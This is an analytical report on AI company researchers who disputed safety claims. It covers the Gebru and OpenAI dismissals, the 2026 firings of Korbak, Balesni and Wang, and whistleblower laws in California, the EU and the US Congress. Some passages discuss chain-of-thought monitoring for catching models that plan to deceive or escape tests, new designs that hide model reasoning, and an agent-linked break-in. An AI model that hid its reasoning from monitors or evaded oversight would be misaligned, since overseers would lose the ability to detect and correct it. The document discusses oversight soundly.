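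The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests). It surveyed them in April and May 2026, about three months before "Pacing the Frontier". The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

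The letter's claim that AI companies may be close to automating AI research doesn't strictly contradict these forecasts, because an AI system could do research without being able to do every other job. But people who expect automated research very soon usually expect AGI well before 2050. Employees of AI companies may know more because they see unreleased models, or they may be more excited about their work than the evidence justifies. The institute itself thinks its median expert substantially underestimates progress, so the employees could well be right. But a legislator who had read only the letter would not know that many experts outside the companies disagreed with the employees.

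### Who is left out

The strongest complaints about exclusion concern texts that outsiders cannot read. In August 2026 the White House discussed a framework for vetting advanced models before release with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the White House had no plans to publish the framework and shared the details only with selected companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy about this. A small developer can't prepare for a test whose rules only its larger competitors know, though publishing some details might help people evade the vetting.

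Inviting everyone also has drawbacks. Each additional participant can insist on softer wording, and a text that a thousand groups accept may commit them to nothing. Bengio's report avoids this by letting one person decide, and the 2023 statement avoided it by being one sentence long. Who takes part should depend on the text's purpose. An expert summary needs people who know the research and disagree about it. A standard used to decide who gets a job also needs people who can speak for applicants.

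Unlike surveys, consensus texts can show a company that its competitors' staff share its worries. No company wants to slow down alone, and each is more likely to consider it if it knows this. Schulman considers this shared awareness the main value of "Pacing the Frontier". A public pledge also gives journalists, investors and employees something specific to ask about. Anyone can now ask Meta which auditor it has hired and which directors sit on its committee, and an evasive answer would be awkward because the company's chief executive wrote the promise.

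Smaller countries can use joint statements to gain influence they lack alone. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports, citing Finland's foreign ministry, that nearly 30 countries have supported a statement calling for independent evaluation of AI. More than 200 researchers and evaluators separately signed a letter in favour of standards for evaluators' independence. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, thinks mid-sized countries could work with California and use their combined economic weight to persuade the largest AI companies to follow such guidelines. Whether the governments supporting the statement agree on how dangerous AI is matters little for this purpose, as long as they would all demand the same evaluation before letting a company sell to them.

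## What happened to researchers who disagreed

Employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" took little risk, because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Researchers take more risk when they dispute something their employer wants to defend, such as a product, a promise or its control over secret research. In the best-known cases the researcher lost their job, resigned or stood to lose a lot of money, though some public critics have kept their jobs.

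Reports of these cases can establish that someone disagreed with their employer and that something bad happened to them afterwards. They are much weaker evidence that the disagreement was the cause, because the employer usually gives a different reason and keeps its evidence private. They also can't show how common retaliation is, since only some disputes become public.

### Google, 2020–2021

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team, and both had worked on the paper that proposed model cards. In 2020 they and several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, which were becoming important to Google's business. They argued that the models use a lot of energy, pick up prejudices from their training data and produce fluent text that readers may wrongly trust.

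Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She replied that she would agree on a date to leave unless Google met her conditions, which included telling her who had criticised the paper. She also sent colleagues an email that sharply criticised the company's record on diversity. On 2 December a manager told her that Google accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and that parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says that she never resigned and that Google fired her.

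Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said the authors had submitted it for internal review only a day before their deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. Gebru's colleagues replied that just under half of all papers arrived with a day's notice or less. If they were right, lateness doesn't explain Google's reaction, although the company could still have had genuine objections to the content. The paper came out in March 2021, so outsiders could read it and judge those objections.

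Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and used a script to search her own work email for evidence of discrimination. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying she had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Companies can reasonably forbid this, but an employee who suspects discrimination may see no other way to preserve the evidence. Google didn't publish enough for outsiders to judge how serious the breach was.

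### OpenAI in 2024

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left the company as of mid-May 2024. Some resigned over safety, two were reportedly fired over alleged leaks, and the article gives no reason for several others, so the figure is not a count of retaliation cases.

OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to Jan Leike's team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. After resigning that month, Leike said that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI announced the same week that it was closing the team. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, but did not say whether the team had received its 20%.

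OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the same team, in April for an alleged leak. By his account, the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending board members a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its technology. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he says the leak was a harmless brainstorming document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

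Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned from OpenAI in April because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected it to cost him about $1.7 million.

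Vox revealed the terms on 17 May. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents he had signed that contained similar powers. He may have signed them without noticing the clause, but the episode shows that a signature can be poor evidence of who approved something. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo should therefore have been able to keep his stake.

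Before May 2024, outsiders could not infer much from a former OpenAI employee's silence, because the person might have had no complaints or might have stayed quiet to protect most of their savings.

Employees also had trouble speaking up inside OpenAI. The company commissioned an investigation after its board tried and failed to remove Altman in November 2023. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

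In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that employees have earned.
- Employees should have an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
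- Current and former employees should be free to raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

The last principle is the most contentious. It requires a company to trust an employee's judgement that the other channels have failed, and an employee who is wrong can't make the information secret again. But without it, a company that ignores internal warnings can also keep them from everyone else. OpenAI replied that it already had ways for staff to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, so they seem to have doubted that they could safely criticise the company under their own names.

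William Saunders, another signer, had resigned from OpenAI in February. Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee that insiders needed a clear point of contact and legal protection if legislators wanted to hear from them. Senator Schatz's office wrote to OpenAI, pointing out that the company required its suppliers to have strict rules against retaliation and asking whether it followed such rules itself. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan also wrote to ask for details of its whistleblower protections because its public comments did not match reports of its actions.

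### What Korbak, Balesni and Wang disputed

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. They had been arguing that the company should keep its models' reasoning visible and let outsiders examine its work.

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Staff can read it to catch a model planning to deceive them or escape from a test. In July 2025 the three researchers and about forty others published a paper that called this ability fragile and urged developers to preserve it. TNW (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also co-wrote it.

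Some AI company staff spent the summer of 2026 discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt them. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

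Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI says Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. The company eventually allowed a limited inquiry. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's own system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

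Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. According to the three researchers, she also coined the term "pacing", which the letter "Pacing the Frontier" made popular. She was one of 394 OpenAI employees who eventually signed the letter. OpenAI endorsed it, so signing it was probably not the reason for her dismissal.

### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but also said he wanted to prevent a race towards models nobody can monitor. The article was also commercially sensitive, because a model's internal design is one of the things rivals would most like to copy.

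Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers and some of their colleagues, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

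Greenblatt denies giving any confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny leaking it. They also say the article damaged their efforts to get competing companies to agree on limits. That is a plausible reason not to leak, though someone who thought the private talks were failing could have seen that as a reason to leak.

OpenAI had grounds to take leaks seriously. The Free Press Journal reports that police had arrested a man on suspicion of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms a few weeks before the dismissals. But the company has not publicly accused any of the three of being The Information's source, so the inquiry may have started with that suspected leak and led to dismissals for other suspected offences.

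### The reasons each side gives

The three researchers say that OpenAI gave them no written explanation. Their accounts of what it told them in person differ:

- **Korbak** says that OpenAI objected to the way he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him which messages it meant. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), he points out that talking to METR was his job.
- **Balesni** says that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that it suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.
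- **Wang** says that OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. It had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she says that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it. Financial Express reports her explanation that her phone mixed the two inboxes together. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once.

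OpenAI's spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access. Wang may have done something else that OpenAI considers serious, but the company has not publicly said what. The spokeswoman also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages.

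On 8 October the researchers published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny acting outside their job mandates and say that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it. They ask the company to bring in outside evaluators as Altman had promised, to avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also mention rumours about a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

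OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October. They said the three had violated "clear policies" on sensitive information, and that the inquiry had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns, and said it forgives good-faith mistakes. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also claimed each of the three broke its policies more than once, and not only in their work with METR. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes the company as alleging a "pattern of misconduct", again without details.

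OpenAI also said that it agreed with the letter's recommendations. This makes retaliation for those particular views somewhat less likely, but expressing agreement was easy. Zvi Mowshowitz argues on his blog, thezvi, that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it.

### Whether OpenAI punished dissent

The researchers' case rests partly on timing. OpenAI dismissed three of its best-known internal critics on the same day, about a month after an embarrassing story about the subject they had been raising. Two of them had talked to outsiders as part of their work. Korbak believes he was fired for his warnings about monitoring, and Balesni wrote on X that the three had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

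But OpenAI had tolerated their criticism for some time. While still employed there, Balesni wrote publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. The leak was new, and two of the three had been in private contact with the man investigators suspected, so a company with no interest in silencing critics might have examined the same people.

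A third possibility is that OpenAI made a mistake. Balesni said part of him would prefer to think that a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep were to blame. Managers may also have mixed motives, enforcing a rule strictly against someone they already find difficult while overlooking the same conduct in others.

OpenAI's claim that the policies were clear is the weakest part of its account. Korbak and Balesni had official reasons to talk to outsiders, and the investigation was the first of its kind. OpenAI could publish the rules that applied in August without revealing anything about the three researchers. The account would be more credible if those rules plainly banned Signal, and would look much worse if they didn't mention messaging apps.

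The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. Suppose that 20 employees had used disappearing messages with outsiders, and six of them were prominent critics. If OpenAI had picked three of the 20 at random to dismiss, the chance that all three would be critics would be 6/20 × 5/19 × 4/18, or just under 2%. Dismissing three critics would therefore strongly suggest selective enforcement, unless the critics' messages were also the most damaging. Security staff questioned other employees besides these three, so OpenAI probably has some of the information needed for this comparison, which outsiders lack.

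### Why outsiders can't settle the facts

OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. This usually protects employees, but it is a poor reason to withhold the details of an accusation from the person accused. Balesni has invited the company to write to the three with its specific concerns.

Trade secrets are a better reason for public silence. OpenAI might have to describe a model's design to prove that someone revealed it. It could still show the evidence to a reviewer bound by confidentiality and publish the reviewer's conclusion. The board's Safety and Security Committee could also examine the evidence, although the committee is part of OpenAI, so the researchers' supporters might not trust its verdict.

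Because the messages were set to disappear, the researchers have lost proof of their innocence if the messages contained nothing secret, and OpenAI may have lost proof of a leak if they did contain secrets. Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is plausible, since it limits what a thief can read on a stolen phone. Using it for official work with an investigator is harder to defend, because both organisations might later need a record.

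METR, which might know whether Korbak told it anything improper, declined to comment on the dismissals. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Leaks and incidents that outsiders discover, such as the Hugging Face break-in, are exceptions. But aggressive leak investigations may discourage further leaks, whether or not the company means to suppress criticism.

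### What has happened since

Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He has a reason to stress this, and the colleagues are anonymous. In the first days after the dismissals, Mowshowitz observed that current OpenAI staff had not commented. In 2020, by comparison, more than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition supporting Gebru. The silence at OpenAI fits Korbak's account, but staff may also have thought they knew too little to take a side.

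Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that on 31 October twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. They also wanted the company to continue its pause on new models until independent oversight existed.

The researchers' main fear, that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, has not come true. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo Research, one of the three, has published a rule that its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be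 enough* (2026).

This gives employees some of the clarity Korbak and his colleagues asked for. But someone who wants to report their own manager is unlikely to use a channel that alerts the company first. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, which helps if they already know whom to ask.

### Staff who resigned or stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, alarmed by METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which had come out a few days earlier. As he left, he warned publicly that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. NDTV reported that he too gave up money, because he left before his equity vested.

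The Wall Street Journal describes no dispute between Coxon and his managers, and his case is not evidence that Anthropic punishes dissent. He may have expected to achieve more by leaving. His warning reached legislators, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed slowing down soon afterwards, though the break-in had already put them under pressure. But when an employee resigns, everyone else loses someone who could see whether the company improves.

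Joshua Achiam publicly criticised OpenAI while working there and stayed at the company. In August 2025, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that campaigned for AI regulation. When the general counsel made the subpoena public in October, OpenAI defended it as a legitimate attempt to find out who was funding its critics. Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that he was possibly risking his whole career by objecting, and that the company must not become a "frightening power". He still worked there nine months later, when he signed "Pacing the Frontier".

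In November 2023 about 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring back Altman. They defied the people legally in charge of the company and kept their jobs, but their side won, so their experience is weak evidence of whether employees could safely oppose Altman himself.

Achiam discussed a dispute that was already public. In the cases of Mitchell, Aschenbrenner, Korbak, Balesni and Wang, the employer said the problem was how the researcher had handled information. AI companies may tolerate criticism and punish only breaches of confidentiality, but the same pattern would appear if their stated reasons were pretexts. The most useful safety criticism usually depends on confidential test results or designs, so the people who make it are also the easiest to accuse of a breach.

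### How common retaliation is

Five dismissals at two companies over six years could be almost all the cases or a small fraction of them. Some people sign agreements that forbid them to talk, and others keep quiet to protect their job prospects. Wang says she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI pushed out in suspicious circumstances, but she did not name the others in that post. Cases at OpenAI may also be better known because journalists watch the company more closely.

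Retaliation can also be too mild to make the news. A critic might lose a promotion, computing time or an invitation to meetings. And employees who expect retaliation may never voice their disagreement, so a company with a very intimidating culture could have no cases of retaliation.

No representative survey of staff at the leading AI developers seems to have asked whether they feel free to dispute a safety claim. The Future of Life Institute sends its questionnaire to companies, and a company can accurately describe a hotline that its staff are afraid to use. Nearly a quarter of the early signers of "Pacing the Frontier" stayed anonymous, which suggests some caution even about a letter that employers endorsed. This is weak evidence, because some signers may have only wanted to avoid publicity.

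A useful survey would ask about specific behaviour, such as whether someone had kept a safety concern to themselves in the past year and why. An outside body would need to run it, since employees who fear their employer won't be frank if the employer can read their answers. It should also include people who left recently, or it would miss those who resigned or lost their jobs after a dispute.

### The cases compared

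| Researcher | Claim or practice disputed | Channel | What followed | Employer's account | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Google, 2020 | Risks of large language models; Google's record on diversity | Research paper and internal emails | Immediate departure | She resigned, and the paper was not good enough | Whether she resigned; why Google acted so quickly |
| Mitchell, Google, 2021 | Google's treatment of Gebru | Public criticism; search of her own email | Dismissal | She took confidential files | How serious the breach was |
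| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Security against theft | Memo to board members | Dismissal | He leaked information; his concerns were not the reason | Whether the document was sensitive; motive |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Whether OpenAI would act responsibly | Resignation; refusal to sign exit terms | Threatened loss of equity | It never took back vested equity, and it dropped the terms | Who at OpenAI knew about the terms |
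| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Promise of computing power for safety research | Internal disagreement, then public resignation | OpenAI closed his team | It had more to do on safety | How much computing power the team received |
| Achiam, OpenAI, 2025 | Subpoena to a nonprofit | Public post | He kept his job | The subpoena was legitimate | Any effect on his career |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Safety of advanced AI development | Public resignation | Wide attention | No dispute with him reported | Whether he could have said the same and stayed |
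| Korbak, OpenAI, 2026 | Monitoring of models; METR's access | Internal warnings; public posts | Dismissal | He mishandled sensitive information | Which messages broke which rule; motive |
| Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Designs that hide a model's reasoning | Internal proposal; talks with a director and an outside researcher | Dismissal | He mishandled sensitive information | Whether he shared any secrets; motive |
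| Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Speed of AI development | Open letter and public posts | Dismissal | She mishandled sensitive information; access to the inbox was not itself the problem | What the problem was; motive |

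## Which laws protect employees who dispute a safety claim

Whistleblower laws protect only certain reports to certain recipients. A company may not legally dismiss a Californian employee for telling the state's Attorney General that it has published a misleading safety document, but the employee probably wouldn't be protected if they gave the same evidence to METR.

Most employees in the United States work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid. A researcher who proves their dismissal was unfair therefore hasn't proved it was illegal.

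### California's SB 53

SB 53 is California's law on the most advanced AI models, and its whistleblower rules apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text passed by the California Legislature, protection works as follows:

1. The person must be a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
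2. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53's safety and disclosure rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They don't have to be right.
3. They must tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem.
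4. The company may not retaliate, or use a contract or policy to prevent the report.
5. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must show that the report probably contributed to what happened to them. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons.

A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. According to the text of the Labor Code on FindLaw, an appeal doesn't suspend that order.

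SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also help create a weapon, such as a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, notes that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count, however large. In New York, by contrast, employees can report a serious danger even if it threatens only one person.

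An older Californian law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, fills part of the gap. It protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 makes it illegal for developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, and for large developers to break their own safety frameworks. An accountant or recruiter who notices either, but is not a covered employee, is therefore protected when reporting it. A vague framework gives staff less to report. For example, xAI's statement that it "may notify" law enforcement is almost impossible to break.

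Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee every month and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director the employee has accused. But LawAI notes that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to identify the employee. Employees also need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

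The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company of this size. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. A California Assembly committee analysis confirms that one of these amendments removed contractors.

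It is too early to know how often employees use these rights. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised yearly summary of covered employees' reports. The reports themselves are exempt from public records requests, so people who relied on a safety claim may never learn of a justified complaint about it.

### The EU's Whistleblower Directive

Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act. Those rules are in *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. The directive covers contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former employees, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report.

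The person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach, which can include a lawful act that defeats the purpose of an EU rule. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. They can also go public if an authority they reported to has taken no appropriate action within three months (six in justified cases), or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency.

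The Directive lists 15 forms of retaliation, including dismissal, bad references, blacklisting and psychiatric referrals. This would help with milder retaliation that rarely makes the news. Whistleblowers also have an easier time in court under the Directive than under California law. Once they show they made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove it had good grounds for its actions. No employment contract can waive these rights.

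People can report concerns about general-purpose models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the models' developers. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets anyone professionally connected to a developer submit reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously. However, eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that the Directive did not automatically protect people who made reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026. Anyone who used the tool during the Hugging Face break-in in July would have had to rely mainly on confidentiality, unless another EU law, such as one on information security, also applied.

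An OpenAI employee in San Francisco can probably use the tool too, but a European court would struggle to get them reinstated. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says American insiders may instead qualify for protection under securities law, and advises them to consult a lawyer before they report.

### The proposed federal law

Six senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, but it is still not law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and that the bill was still pending on 5 November.

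The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, breaches of federal law on AI, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. According to *S. 1792*, a summary on the bill-tracking site LegisLetter, they could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, and a worker who suffered retaliation could win back their job and double their lost pay.

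The part about failing to respond to a danger matters most, because few laws yet forbid the risks that AI researchers worry about. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the employees behind the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had this problem. The three writers support protection for AI whistleblowers but want Congress to widen the current proposals.

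### Securities law and OpenAI's agreements

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids companies from hindering anyone who wants to tell it about possible securities violations. In July 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI under this rule. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reports the allegation that OpenAI's agreements prohibited employees from talking to the SEC about securities violations and made them waive any right to SEC whistleblower rewards.

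An agreement can itself violate this rule, so a complaint doesn't need a victim, whereas a retaliation claim does. OpenAI had begun to release former employees from its exit terms in May, but the whistleblowers argued in their letter that this was not enough. They cited the SEC's 2015 case against the engineering company KBR, which the agency penalised even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording.

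Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI for its revised agreements, the number of employees who had requested permission to talk to federal authorities, and information about any SEC investigations. The SEC does not seem to have published a finding on the agreements, so the allegation remains unproven.

Securities law protects employees who dispute a safety claim only if the claim could have misled investors. An employee might argue this if a company told investors that its models were under control while hiding evidence that they weren't. To sue for retaliation under the Dodd-Frank Act, the main law on SEC whistleblowers, the employee must first have reported to the SEC.

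### Where protection runs out

| Situation | California | EU | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor reports a breach | Not protected | Protected | Protected |
| A danger breaks no law | Covered employees only, and only for catastrophic risks | Protected if it defeats the purpose of an EU rule | Protected if the company fails to respond properly to a specific danger |
| A safety document is misleading | Any employee can report a suspected breach of SB 53 | Protected if it may breach the AI Act | Unclear |
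| Someone tells a private evaluator | Not protected | Usually not protected | Probably not protected |
| The proof contains a trade secret | A contract can't block a protected report | Lawful if the person reasonably thinks the secret is necessary to reveal the breach | Unclear |

Excluding contractors matters because AI companies often hire them to attack models and look for weaknesses. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are an employee. SB 53 would also give an evaluator no claim if it reported a developer to California's Attorney General and the developer then cancelled its contract. The EU's Directive, by contrast, lists cancelling a contract for services as a form of retaliation.

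The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also protects American employees. It gives people immunity when they confidentially reveal a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Whistleblower Network News reports that the whistleblowers' lawyers cited the Act against OpenAI's agreements. Someone who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law might not qualify for immunity, and would have to rely on SB 53's ban on contracts that prevent such reports.

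In the EU, employees also lose protection for how they obtained the evidence if obtaining it was itself a crime, such as breaking into a colleague's account.

### What companies promise their staff

Company policies can go further than these laws by covering lesser dangers or more people. For example, the reporting routes at OpenAI and in Anthropic's 2025 policy cover any breach of the company's own safety framework. No such route is confirmed at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, but SB 53 requires each company to have one if it counts as a large developer. Companies can rewrite their own policies, and an employee may find it hard to enforce them in court.

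Anthropic has been more specific about what staff can tell evaluators. The Wall Street Journal reports that the company told staff to share information with METR, except in certain categories such as model designs. This protects its most valuable secrets while letting employees judge fairly easily whether a message is allowed. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research depends more on which employees the company has approved.

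### Why employers want limits

A company can't undo a leak of a model's design, and leaked details of its security measures could help someone steal the model itself. An employee who sees only part of a project may also underestimate what a document reveals.

Outside reviews also depend on trust, because companies would probably let evaluators in less often if any employee could give them more than the company had agreed to. In CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, OpenAI says that its work requires "a high degree of trust" and that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. The three researchers it dismissed reply that the company had encouraged them to draw on such organisations' expertise.

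These are good reasons to be careful about who can receive a protected report. EU authorities may use trade secrets in a report only as far as they need to follow it up, whereas a private evaluator's duties usually depend on its contract. But the argument is much weaker against reports to authorities, and it assumes that they can understand the evidence. LawAI says that California's agencies still need access to specialist expertise, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when a danger breaks no law. Legislators could meet most of the employers' concerns by adding evaluators with a legal duty of confidentiality to the list of recipients.

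### An employee who talks to an evaluator

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests models for a large developer and helps an outside evaluator examine one of them. She believes the system card misleads the public about a catastrophic risk by omitting a failed test. She sends the evaluator the test result and a description of the model's design. Her employer, which calls both confidential, fires her.

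She is probably a covered employee, and the missing test may give her reasonable cause to suspect a breach of SB 53. But her message to the evaluator isn't a protected report, even if she is right about the system card, because the evaluator is neither a public authority nor someone with power over her inside the company. If the company had authorised her to share this material, she broke no rule, but she works at will, so that alone would not make her dismissal illegal.

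Her position is much better if she had already told her manager that the card was misleading, because the law protects that report. She could argue that the company dismissed her for the report and used the message as an excuse. If she showed that the report had contributed to the decision, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for the message alone. A written rule against sharing designs and a record of dismissing others who broke it would be strong evidence. If the company had only warned a colleague who sent similar material, it would probably struggle to prove this.

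In Paris, her message to the evaluator would usually be unprotected too, since a private message is not a public disclosure. But the Directive allows companies to have a third party run their internal reporting channel, so her message could count as an internal report if her employer had chosen the evaluator to do this. She would still need reasonable grounds to think that describing the design was necessary to reveal the breach.

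The main facts a court would need are:

- what the company had authorised her to share, with whom and through which channels;
- what she actually sent, and whether the evaluator already had access to it;
- whether she had made a protected report before, and whether the people who dismissed her knew about it;
- when the company began to investigate her, and why;
- how it treated other employees who did the same thing.

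Similar facts would matter in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni both say they raised concerns inside the company, but a general warning about future model designs or METR's access is protected only if it meets the legal tests for reporting a breach or a catastrophic danger. A court would have to read the warnings, the messages, and the policies that OpenAI says the researchers broke. Most of these are not public.

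## What outside reviewers of company claims may see and publish

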